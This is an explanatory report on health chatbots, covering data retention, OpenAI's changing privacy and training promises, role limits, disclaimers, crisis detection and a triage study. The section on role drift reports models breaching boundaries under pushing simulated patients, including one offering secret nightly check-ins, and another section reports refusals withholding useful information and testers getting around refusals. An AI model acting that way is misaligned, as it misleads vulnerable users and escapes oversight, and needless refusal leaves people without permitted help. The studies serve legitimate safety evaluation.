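The invented chatbot has about 200,000 conversations a month. If it deletes each one after 30 days, a thief who copies the whole store gets about 200,000 conversations. If it has kept everything for two years, the thief gets 24 times as many, or about 4.8 million, including 96 instead of four from a user who has been there throughout. About one conversation in 2,000 reveals acute risk, so the stolen file would contain about 2,400 of those conversations instead of about 100.

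Deletion limits how much an intruder can steal at once, but one who reads the store unnoticed for two months gets the 200,000 conversations already there and another 400,000 as they arrive. Backups can also undo this limit. If the health system deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps its backups for 90, the oldest conversation it holds is 120 days old, and about 800,000 conversations are exposed.

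A short limit also deletes records that people need. A user may want to compare this month's readings with last year's, and somebody may complain in March about an answer from January. For the first case, the health system can keep dates and glucose values for as long as the user wishes and delete the rest of the conversation. For the second, it can let users and staff mark a conversation for keeping. If they mark one in 200, it would keep 1,000 marked conversations a month, or 24,000 after two years. A thief would then get about 224,000 conversations in all, instead of 4.8 million. However, the marked conversations would include many of the most sensitive ones, so they need the strictest access controls.

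A 30-day deletion period may also start only when the user acts. OpenAI keeps the data that ChatGPT syncs from a connected source until the user disconnects the source, then deletes the data within 30 days. Disconnecting doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already quoted in her conversations, and these can create memories that ChatGPT uses in later chats, so she could easily believe that she has deleted everything when she hasn't. To clear everything, she has to disconnect the source and delete both the conversations and the memories. If she was an early tester, she also has to check an old Health project, where OpenAI left her earlier chats and files.

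### Training and advertising

An operator that excludes data from model training marks that data and filters it out before building a training set. The main reason to do this is that training is hard to reverse, and a model may occasionally reproduce rare passages from its training text. OpenAI said in January that it also trains its models not to retain personal information from chats.

During 2026 OpenAI changed what it excludes, as the table shows.

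| 2026 | Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Excluded from training | Excluded from ad targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Only in the health space | All conversations, files and memories in the space | The same, and no ads in the space |
| July | Any chat, with permission | Synced data and conversations that use it, whatever the user's setting | The same |
| 19 November | Any chat, with permission | Synced data | Synced data |

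The July rule protected fewer conversations than the January one. In January, a user who typed her symptoms into the health space was protected without connecting any data. From July, a conversation was protected only if ChatGPT used connected data, and other health conversations followed the user's ordinary training setting.

In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, OpenAI still promises not to train its foundation models on synced data or use it to target ads. But conversations that mention this data "may be used to improve our models", depending on the user's settings, and so may content that OpenAI derives from the data. The help page confirms this and tells users who object to turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

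OpenAI does not train on the HbA1c of 8.1% in the user's synced record. But when ChatGPT tells her that her HbA1c has risen to 8.1% and asks how she has been sleeping, OpenAI may train on that reply and her answer unless she has turned the setting off. With the setting on, the exclusion protects only what never comes up in conversation, which is probably most of a long medical record.

OpenAI's stated reason, "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant", deserves some weight. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health, and a model that learns from real misunderstandings of lab results might explain them better. Users can also refuse, but the same switch covers health and other conversations, so they can't contribute one kind and withhold the other. Those who relied on the July promise had no reason to look at the switch, because OpenAI had told them that it made no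 difference for health conversations. OpenAI does not say in the notice whether the new rule applies to conversations from before the change, and it says only that it "may" send an email or other notification about material changes.

A separate health switch, off until the user turns it on, would have served OpenAI's purpose and surprised users much less. Fewer people would contribute, and those who did would not be typical of all users. I think that loss is acceptable for data this sensitive, and Yener and colleagues recommend two methods that reduce it, federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds carefully measured random noise so that no single person's data noticeably changes the result.

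OpenAI also changed its wording on advertising. In July it promised not to use synced data, or conversations that use that data, to target ads. In the November notice and on the current help page, the promise covers only the synced data. This does not show that OpenAI targets ads with such conversations, but neither page rules it out. The January promise was broader than July's because it excluded all ads in the health space, even those chosen without using a person's health questions.

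Companies can still analyse and use health conversations that they exclude from training. OpenAI based its January figure of 230 million weekly health users on a "de-identified analysis" of conversations. In its November notice, it also reserves the right to use health information for customer support, preventing fraud and misuse, and meeting legal obligations.

### Limits on suppliers

Few operators handle a conversation alone. In the January version, the company b.well fetched medical records for ChatGPT. When a user disconnected her records, OpenAI also had b.well's copy deleted, a step operators can easily forget. Wellness apps that the user enabled could receive relevant parts of the health conversation, along with her IP address, device type, language settings and approximate location.

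In its November notice, OpenAI lists the kinds of vendors that process personal data, including hosting, customer service and safety monitoring, but does not name them. It says they process the data only to perform their duties. OpenAI may also disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction, the sort of event that alarmed 23andMe's customers. It says it does not sell personal data.

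New features can add companies to the chain that handles a user's data. In October OpenAI began letting some US subscribers text their "dot", an AI agent that keeps working between conversations, through a company called Linq. The dot uses the same plugins by text as in the app, and OpenAI lists dots on its current help page among the places where the health feature is arriving. Someone who texts her dot about a lab result would presumably send that information through Linq, though nothing in her hospital's portal would lead her to expect that.

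The invented health system should sign contracts that forbid suppliers from reusing messages, require the model provider to delete each message after replying, and make every supplier pass deletion requests on to its own subcontractors. A contract lets the health system sue after a leak but does not prevent one, so it is safer to send less data. The chatbot's server can replace the user's name and record number with a random label before it passes a message to the model provider, then restore them when the reply arrives. As with access codes, the server will miss some identifying details in free text.

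### Running the model on the user's phone

If the language model runs on the user's phone, the conversation never has to leave it. The operator then holds no conversations that could leak or that a court could demand, and has no supplier to supervise. For a mood diary, this may be the best protection available.

The drawbacks are mostly medical. A phone can run only a small model, which usually knows less and reasons less well than the large ones in data centres, and old phones may not be able to run even that. The operator also can't see the mistakes the model makes. MARVIN's team audits conversation logs every week, which it couldn't do if the logs stayed on patients' phones. The invented health system would not know whether its software had recognised 90 or 10 of the 100 users at acute risk.

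Storing data on the phone also has risks. A partner may know the passcode, an automatic backup may copy the chats to another company's servers, and the app may still send usage statistics that reveal when somebody opened the page on suicidal thoughts. A reasonable compromise for the invented chatbot is to keep the mood diary and glucose log on the phone, and send a question to the larger model only when the small one cannot answer it. The app should show the user what it is about to send.

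### What apps disclose and what users believe

Users can't see most of these controls, so they depend on what the operator tells them. Yener and colleagues found that operators often told them very little. They chose 12 apps from 120 search results in the two main app stores and checked the apps' sign-up screens, settings and privacy policies.

| What the researchers looked for | Apps out of 12 |
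|---|---|
| Privacy policy shown at sign-up | 6 |
| Choice to refuse data sharing at sign-up | 2 |
| Option to limit data collection during use | 7 |
| Download of the user's own health information | 3 |
| Extra account security such as two-step verification | 1 |
| Policy states how long the app keeps data | 5 |
| Policy explains how the app handles health data specifically | 4 |
| Policy states clearly what happens after a breach | 0 |

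Only about a fifth of the policies mentioned encryption. The counts are small, and a few could be off by one or two. Two researchers separately rated one app, with moderate to substantial agreement across 59 checklist items (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then divided the remaining apps, so only one person rated each of those. The researchers also saw only what a user sees, so they could not tell whether an app protected data better or worse than its policy suggested. GoodRx, for example, sent users' data to advertisers after promising not to.

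Users' own caution does not make up for these gaps. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited by Yener and colleagues, found that people often failed to recognise privacy risks in AI-generated text and sometimes preferred replies containing sensitive details to safer ones. People who worked with an AI agent also disclosed significantly more sensitive information. The young adults in Jeon's workshop thought of privacy risks mainly as gossip among friends, which a chatbot does reduce.

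Longer privacy policies won't correct this. Lammert and colleagues warn that extensive legal information can overload patients who are already distressed. They suggest a layered format that puts a short summary before the details. An operator can check whether new users understand the summary by asking them a yes-or-no question, such as "If you disconnect your hospital record, will we also delete the results quoted in your chats?" For ChatGPT the answer would be no. If only about half of users answer correctly, they are doing no better than guessing, and the operator should rewrite the summary.

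### Testing a privacy promise

The easiest test is to keep and compare dated copies of the operator's pages. In the autumn copy of its help page, OpenAI promised not to train on connected records "and conversations that use it", whatever the user's setting. Today the corresponding sentence leaves out the conversations. Someone who read only the current page would see a reassuring statement about synced data but wouldn't know that the promise used to be broader.

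Small qualifiers can also weaken a privacy promise. On the help page for the first version of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI states several times that it does not train on health information, but once, in the answer about HIPAA, it says that it does not do so "by default". The user or the company can change a default. A promise not to train "foundation models" leaves room for training smaller ones, and "we do not sell" leaves room for sharing.

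Other promises need a test account and some invented facts. Here a kiwi allergy will do, provided the tester doesn't have one.

| Promise | What to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| We collect only what we need | Refuse every optional request at sign-up | The chatbot won't answer without contacts or tracking |
| Health chats stay separate | Mention the allergy in a health chat, then ask in an ordinary chat which foods to avoid | The reply mentions kiwi |
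| You can delete your data | Delete the chat and any memories, wait for the stated period, then request an export | The allergy is in the export |
| We don't share data with advertisers | Record the app's network traffic while typing | The app contacts advertising companies |
| Your data is encrypted | Ask who can decrypt it and whether the operator logs access | The operator can't answer |

A test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that does, because the chatbot may not have mentioned kiwi, and the app's servers may pass data on without the tester being able to see it.

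Nobody can test exclusion from training this way, because a model that has learned from a conversation may never repeat it. An operator can back up its promise by letting an independent auditor enter unusual invented sentences in test accounts with training turned off, then search the training data for them later. Finding the sentences would show that the filter had failed, while not finding them would be reasonable evidence that it works for ordinary conversations. The auditor should repeat the search whenever the operator changes its terms or adds a supplier.

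## Keeping the chatbot within its stated role

An operator that says its chatbot gives support, not care, has made another promise that a language model can break in any reply. Suppose the invented health system has chosen the explaining version of its diabetes chatbot, which gives only general information. A user asks why diabetes makes people tired, then why he is tired, then whether to skip tonight's tablet. The model will answer the third question as fluently as the first unless the operator has built in a safeguard.

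### From a written role to a reply

The developer first defines the chatbot's role in two lists, one of tasks it performs and one of tasks it refuses. The lists need enough detail that two people would sort the same message in the same way. "Never give this user a dose, a change of dose or a diagnosis" is clearer than "No medical advice", which might or might not cover explaining what metformin does. The developer puts the rules, with examples, into the instructions sent to the model with every message. The rules also cover how the chatbot describes itself. It can have a name, but calling itself "Nurse Ana" or saying "in my clinical opinion" would claim a qualification it doesn't have.

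Instructions only make a forbidden answer less likely, so developers add controls outside the model. Software can check each incoming message and answer some requests with a fixed reply. For permitted questions, it can search a set of approved documents, such as the clinic's leaflets, and instruct the model to answer only from the passages it finds. A filter can then check the draft before the user sees it, for instance by looking for a number followed by "units". All of these controls sometimes fail. The model can misread a leaflet, and a filter that looks for doses won't catch "maybe go a little higher tonight".

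Limiting a chatbot to approved sources also helps with a weakness of general assistants, whose answers may not show where the information came from. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. Answers were scored from 0 to 4 for showing their author, sources, disclosures and date. The median score was 0 for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 1 for Copilot and Perplexity. A clinic that limits its chatbot to its own leaflets at least knows who wrote the material and when.

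The chatbot should also tell users at the start that it is a program and that no nurse is reading their messages. Operators often put this information elsewhere. Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) audited the mental health chatbot Woebot in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* and found that its website acknowledged the chatbot's limits, but that crucial information was often buried deep in its resources.

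### Sorting five messages

Chen and colleagues propose four questions for deciding what a chatbot may handle: how bad a wrong answer would be, whether the request is urgent, whether it needs the patient's own data, and whether the user can trace the important claims to a current, authoritative source. Under their scheme, the chatbot can answer low-risk general questions if it shows its sources. A professional should review moderate-risk answers, and anything urgent or high-risk should go to a clinician. The researchers did not test the scheme, so the table applies it to five messages to the invented chatbot.

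| Message | Cost of a wrong answer | Urgency | Personal data needed | Traceable source | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What does HbA1c mean?" | Low | None | No | Yes | Answer from the clinic's leaflet and link to it |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with metformin?" | Moderate, but high with kidney disease | Hours | Yes, kidney function | Yes, for the general rule | Give the general warning and a pharmacist's number |
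| "My morning readings have been high all week. Should I take more insulin?" | High | Days | Yes | Not for this user | Decline to suggest a dose and offer the diabetes nurse |
| "I've felt flat for weeks and can't be bothered to cook" | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, for self-help advice | Reply warmly, offer information and an appointment |
| "I'm shaking and sweating and can't think straight" | Very high | Minutes | Ideally a glucose reading | Yes, for first aid | Show prepared first-aid text and the emergency number at once |

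The four questions work well for the first and third messages. On ibuprofen, a chatbot that checked only for a good source would give the general rule to someone whose kidney problems make the drug unsafe, so the operator has to ask all four questions and act on the worst answer. The message about feeling flat isn't a question, and the chatbot would have to learn more to judge its urgency, which moves it towards assessing the user. The scheme falls short on the last message because low blood sugar needs sugar within minutes, so sending the user to a clinician is right but too slow by itself. Clinicians should write the reply to such a message in advance.

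### How Flo Health built "Expert"

Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, turned safety principles into rules of this kind for Expert, its chatbot on sexual well-being. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. Every author is a Flo employee or consultant, including Parsons, who is at the Oxford Internet Institute.

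A team of 28, including four clinicians, worked through "what if" questions and logged each hazard with a way to reduce it. Because the chatbot, Expert, was meant to educate and not treat, the team ruled out diagnosis, triage and emergency advice, and offered it only to women who had already used the app's sexual wellness programme. Expert's instructions contained 28 medical and 16 product rules, each with its reasoning and good and bad examples, and ended with a recap of the critical rules. If a user asked about a symptom or condition outside the programme, Expert was to say that it could discuss only the programme and suggest a healthcare provider.

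The team also built a "Critic", a second language model that checked Expert's replies against the same rules. Doctors then judged the replies themselves.

| Test | Items reviewed | Clinically inaccurate | Could cause considerable or significant harm | Could cause major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared test cases | 820 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Doctors trying to break it | 360 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Release to about 3% of eligible users | 5,195 | 47 | 2 | 0 |

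These are good results, with an error rate below 1% in real use. But even with no major harm found in 5,195 dialogues, the true rate could be as high as roughly one in 1,700, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. Confirming that the rate was within Flo's own limit of one in 5,000 would have taken about 15,000 dialogues without a seriously harmful reply. At a rate of one in 1,700, a chatbot with 200,000 conversations a month could produce more than 100 of these replies each month.

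The Critic did worse with real users than on prepared examples, where it caught 96% of the bad replies and 84% of its warnings were correct. In the live release, it missed some inaccurate or potentially unsafe replies that clinicians found, so the team concluded that clinicians had to keep reviewing conversations. The published results also measure accuracy and harm much better than they measure whether the chatbot stayed within its role. McGee and colleagues write that Expert "generally" followed its rules when users asked for something out of scope, but they do not report how often. No prepared test case had more than three user messages.

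### Laws on titles and disclosure

California has extended its rules on professional titles to AI. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), explains that the older rules explicitly covered only people and corporations that posed as medical providers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets the licensing boards enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected term in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use is a separate violation. If the invented chatbot served only Californians and opened every conversation with "Hello, I'm Nurse Ana", the health system would commit 200,000 violations a month.

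The law doesn't require a disclaimer, and it doesn't stop a chatbot without a professional title from telling someone how to manage their insulin. The law probably wouldn't cover a name like "Expert" either, because the name belongs to no licensed profession, though it suggests the same authority. A separate California rule requires clinics, with some exemptions, to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person.

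Other states have followed quickly. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 29 new health AI laws in 20 states in the first half of the year, and seven of those states set rules for consumer chatbots. Tennessee and Idaho barred chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Another Idaho law requires operators to disclose that a service is AI if a reasonable user might think it human, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 1, 2026* (2026). In Utah, members of regulated occupations must prominently disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Update* (2025). Texas has required licensed practitioners to tell patients about AI use since 1 January 2026, according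 to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* (2026). Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds a growing number of bans on impersonating licensed professionals and notes that the federal CHATBOT Act has the same aim. Some states go further and ban AI therapy itself.

The hypothetical health system could meet most of these duties in every state by using no clinical titles, telling users at the start of each conversation that they are talking to a program, and always showing how to reach a person. It would still need a lawyer to check each state's requirements for wording and timing.

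### Models have mostly stopped saying they aren't doctors

Operators can't count on the model to remind users that it isn't a medical professional. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five developers 500 medical questions, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

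The decline in disclaimers is real, but the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and the 2025 figure averages only four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were also poorly distributed across topics, appearing in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can do harm within hours.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which newer models give very often. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions based on 19 mental health cases. Each case came in three versions, from a clinician, from a caregiver and from the person affected. Only 11% of answers contained a not-a-doctor disclaimer, while 85% advised seeing a professional, rising to 95% when the writer was a caregiver or patient. The figures for this advice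 are less reliable than the disclaimer figure, since human coders agreed with each other on only 77% of answers and found such advice less often than the software did. Twenty-one models gave the disclaimer in under 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%.

A health system that switches to a newer or cheaper model may lose or gain a disclaimer even if its own instructions stay the same. Both teams queried the models directly rather than through a product's interface. An operator can put the disclaimer in that interface, where a model update will not remove it.

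### What disclaimers change

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but experiments give little reason to expect much from that. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a feverish child. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion when the reply had a disclaimer, compared with 41% to almost 90% when it didn't. The scenarios also differed in accuracy and tone and came in a fixed order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. It does show that people can't be relied on to catch errors. When a chatbot said a headache with visual disturbance was probably due to eye strain or dehydration, 36% thought the advice was accurate.

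*The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers did little to reduce trust when the surrounding text seemed clear and authoritative, and that moving or bolding them made no significant difference. Disclaimers can even make advice seem more authoritative. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an experiment with voice assistants, one participant liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others found the advice more believable without it, and most said it reminded them to be careful.

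Longer warnings can lower people's trust in a chatbot without making them surer about when to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults that compared the line "AI can make mistakes" with a set of cards, each explaining a risk with an example conversation. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the line. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general ones. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though they did so for participants who already understood how language models work. The cards also did not change people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine when they wanted company, which matters for a chatbot that talks about low mood.

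The participants were paid to read the cards once, with a five-second delay on each, so an operator should expect less from busy users. Participants' comments suggest that the cards lacked specific guidance, because people concluded that they should be careful and verify but rarely said what they would verify or how.

Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings tied to the symptom and paired with an action. This approach fits the evidence better than a standard disclaimer, though they didn't test it. If a user asks about ibuprofen, "I can't see your kidney results, and they matter here, so ask a pharmacist before you take it" is more useful than "I'm an AI and can't give medical advice" because it explains the limit and tells the user what to do.

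### How roles drift over long conversations

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how soon models leave their role in long conversations. They had a language model play 50 invented patients who talked with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. In one version the patient followed a planned path from everyday worries to pressing demands, while in the other the patient adapted, pushing wherever the last reply had softened. A language model acting as judge ended the conversation at the first breach of a boundary.

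The models crossed a boundary in about 87% of the planned conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. The first breach came on average at turn 9.2 in the planned conversations and turn 4.6 in the adaptive ones. In one case, a newly sober patient distrusted the health system, and Gemini agreed to be his private sponsor, with strict nightly check-ins "just between you and me".

The patients' scripts were written to provoke a breach, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. All three models also have successors that may go longer without a breach. The kinds of breach are more informative. About half were guarantees such as "you will definitely be fine", a fifth involved taking on a professional role, and an eighth encouraged dependence. Direct medical advice was rare, so an output filter that looks for doses and diagnoses would miss most of the breaches.

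Cheng and colleagues argue that repeated reassurance, such as "you will definitely be fine", can feed the cycle of checking and avoidance in people with panic or obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though some people would call it ordinary kindness. A more obvious danger with the invented chatbot is that a user who is told her readings will certainly come down may put off ringing the clinic.

Expert's test cases had three messages or fewer, so they would have ended before most of the planned conversations went wrong. Its recap of the critical rules is a sensible remedy, since the instructions make up a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows, but Flo did not compare Expert with and without it. An operator could also repeat the rules next to each new message, or suggest starting a new conversation after 15 turns. Someone in the middle of describing a bad week could lose context that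 way, so the chatbot should offer to carry over a short summary.

### The cost of refusing

Critics say that refusals and repeated warnings drive people away, or that people learn to ignore them. The evidence that people ignore them is fairly good, but the evidence that they drive people away is thinner because none of these experiments followed users over weeks. Young adults in Jeon's workshop disliked a chatbot that responded with referrals after they had confided in it. One of Zhou's participants decided that AI "can not be trusted", which could mean healthy caution or giving up on a useful tool. People who want an answer may also push until they get one. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers often got around the chatbots' refusals, which seemed to depend more on the product and the date than on the health complaint.

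Cautious chatbots can also withhold information people need. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked models an open question about what they would recommend, 92% of the answers to clinicians included it, but only 18% of the answers to patients did. When asked specifically about medication, the models recommended it to patients 79% of the time, but a patient who doesn't know that a medicine exists is unlikely to ask. Expert's design created a similar problem, because one of its example refusals was for "How is endometriosis diagnosed?", a general question that many leaflets answer.

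Filters can also flag good replies. If the Critic's test contained equal numbers of good and bad replies, its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the good ones. Flo used the Critic to choose replies for review. If Flo had used it to block replies instead, and one reply in 100 had broken a rule, it would have stopped 96 bad replies and about 1,800 good ones out of every 10,000.

The criticism is strongest against chatbots that refuse whole topics and repeat the same sentence, and weak when a chatbot refuses a particular task, such as choosing an insulin dose, but explains why and offers something else. A modest role may not disappoint many users either, since the patients and caregivers interviewed for *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly saw chatbots as a supplement to nurses. The invented chatbot should give general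 information freely, including the names of treatments to ask about, and firmly decline anything that depends on the user's own body.

### Signs that the role is slipping

| Sign | What it might look like | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | "Your readings will definitely come down" | Promises about outcomes, per 1,000 replies |
| Borrowed authority | "As someone who treats diabetes, I'd wait" | Any clinical title or claim to professional experience |
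| Personal instructions | "Skip the tablet tonight" | Doses, diagnoses and treatment advice to this user |
| Promises the product can't keep | "I'll check on you every night, in confidence" | Offers of secrecy or follow-up |
| Dependence | "You can always tell me instead of your sister" | Replies that steer users away from other people |
| Fading empathy | The same stock phrase after every sad message | Repeated phrases late in a conversation |
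| Needless refusal | Declining to explain HbA1c | Permitted test questions refused |
| Mistaken users | "Thanks, nurse" | Messages that treat the chatbot as a clinician |

The operator should record the turn at which each sign appears, because an average over all replies hides drift that starts late in a conversation. A random sample of conversations hides it too. If 5% of the invented chatbot's conversations ran past 15 turns, a random sample of 200 would include only about ten of them, so reviewers should draw a separate sample of, say, 100 long conversations.

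Before release and after every model change, the health system can run long simulated conversations. *TherapyProbe* (2026) offers a template that uses 12 clinically grounded personas, one model to play the patient, and another to check for six kinds of failure, including boundary erosion and fading empathy. Chen and colleagues recommend repeating a small fixed set of representative and high-risk questions after each update. Clinicians should read some of the same conversations as the automated judge, since Flo's Critic looked reliable until it was used with real users. If guarantees are twice as common after turn 15 as before turn 5, the operator can change how it repeats the rules, then rerun the same conversations to see whether the gap closes.

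## Recognising when a user needs a clinician

A chatbot can stay within its role and still fail a user who needs more than that role allows. If a man's shaking, sweating and confusion point to low blood sugar, politely refusing to give medical advice doesn't help him. The chatbot first has to recognise that he needs help immediately.

Some systems only decide whether a user is in danger. Researchers judge these by sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Other systems perform triage, judging how urgently a person needs care and where to seek it. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage is advising more urgent care than it requires.

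### Four ways to detect danger

The simplest method is a set of fixed rules. The developer lists triggers, such as "kill myself", "chest pain" or a typed glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, which needs immediate treatment, and the software reacts the same way whenever one appears. Clinicians can read the whole list and know how the software will respond. But rules miss any wording that nobody listed. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of slang such as "13'ing" for suicide and "relief lines" for scars from self-harm. Rules also react to harmless remarks like "this diet is killing me". *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes rules that try to screen out exaggeration, denials, quotations and talk about other people. Each exception removes some false alarms but may hide a real one,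 because people in danger also joke about it or deny it.

A separate classifier is a second model that only sorts messages into risk and no risk. It can recognise wordings that nobody listed, and the operator can keep it when the chatbot's main model changes. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, tested one on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them mental health crises. It detected 99.0% of the crises and correctly classified 99.2% of the other messages. OpenAI's and NVIDIA's general moderation filters, which developers use to catch many kinds of harmful content, detected only 42% and 76% of the crises. The filters were not built for all the same categories, but an operator that relied on one of them would miss many crises.

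Verily's test was fairly easy because about 91% of the crisis messages were explicit and each message came without a surrounding conversation. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, the classifier's sensitivity stayed at 98.2% but its specificity fell to 85.9%.

The model that writes a chatbot's replies can also detect signs of danger, since it has the whole conversation as context. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the team. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's separate classifier missed it, but the main model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. Overall, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier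 had missed, and the main model had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

However, a model's judgement is hard to predict and can change with any update. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a simulated crisis in which Gemini referred to a suicidal wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Some operators nevertheless rely only on instructions to the model to handle emergencies. One example is a public chatbot for maternal and child health in South Carolina, described by Torkian and Zhou (2026) in *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation*. Their published check lists one emergency scenario, which the chatbot passed. This shows that the feature exists but gives little indication of how often it works.

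A gate checks each message before the chatbot answers and can change the answer. Areias, Botelho and colleagues built one at the company Sword Health and describe it in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026). A small classifier reads the new message together with the earlier ones. If it suspects self-harm or harm to others, a slower reasoning model checks whether the danger is real or the user is speaking figuratively or about the past. If it judges the danger to be real, the gate gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow in its reply.

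Psychologists labelled simulated conversations to test the gate. Across 400 whole conversations, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 85%, but it often reacted late. Of the 264 dangerous conversations, it first reacted at the same message as the psychologists in 55%, earlier in 2%, one message late in 14%, and two or more messages late in 21%. It missed the other 8%. Some of the delay reflects real uncertainty, because the psychologists often disagreed with one another about the exact message.

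The gate raised the estimated chance that psychologists would judge a reply to an at-risk user to be a proper escalation from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. The gate's main weakness is that messages the small classifier labels safe never reach the reasoning model.

These methods miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The system in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* takes the highest risk level that any detector reports, so a calm voice cannot offset alarming words. However, false alarms from every detector add up. The invented health system would also need detectors for physical emergencies, since Verily's and Sword Health's detect only psychiatric and social dangers and would miss the man with low blood sugar.

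### The Nature Medicine test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of a chatbot's triage is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in February. The test ran from 9 to 11 January, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which then used a small model called gpt-5-mini.

The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied four details in the resulting 60 cases: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as lack of insurance stood in the way of care. Each detail had two options, which gave 16 conditions per case and 960 responses in total. Three doctors set the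 correct urgency, choosing one level for half the cases and accepting either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

The table shows the results for cases with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
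| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

The 35% and 48% in the abstract are the shares answered correctly, but they are easy to misread as error rates because they appear in a sentence about dangerous failures.

The widely reported figure that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 covered only two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies and done worse when the danger lay in how the illness would develop. In one asthma response,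 it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but still advised waiting.

ChatGPT Health gave a patient with ketoacidosis worse advice when he included blood results, which matters for anyone building a diabetes chatbot. When he gave only symptoms, it sent him to the emergency department all 16 times. When he added mildly abnormal blood results, it told him to wait five times out of 16, once describing his potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Test results improved accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% across all the cases with one correct level, but they did not help with the emergencies.

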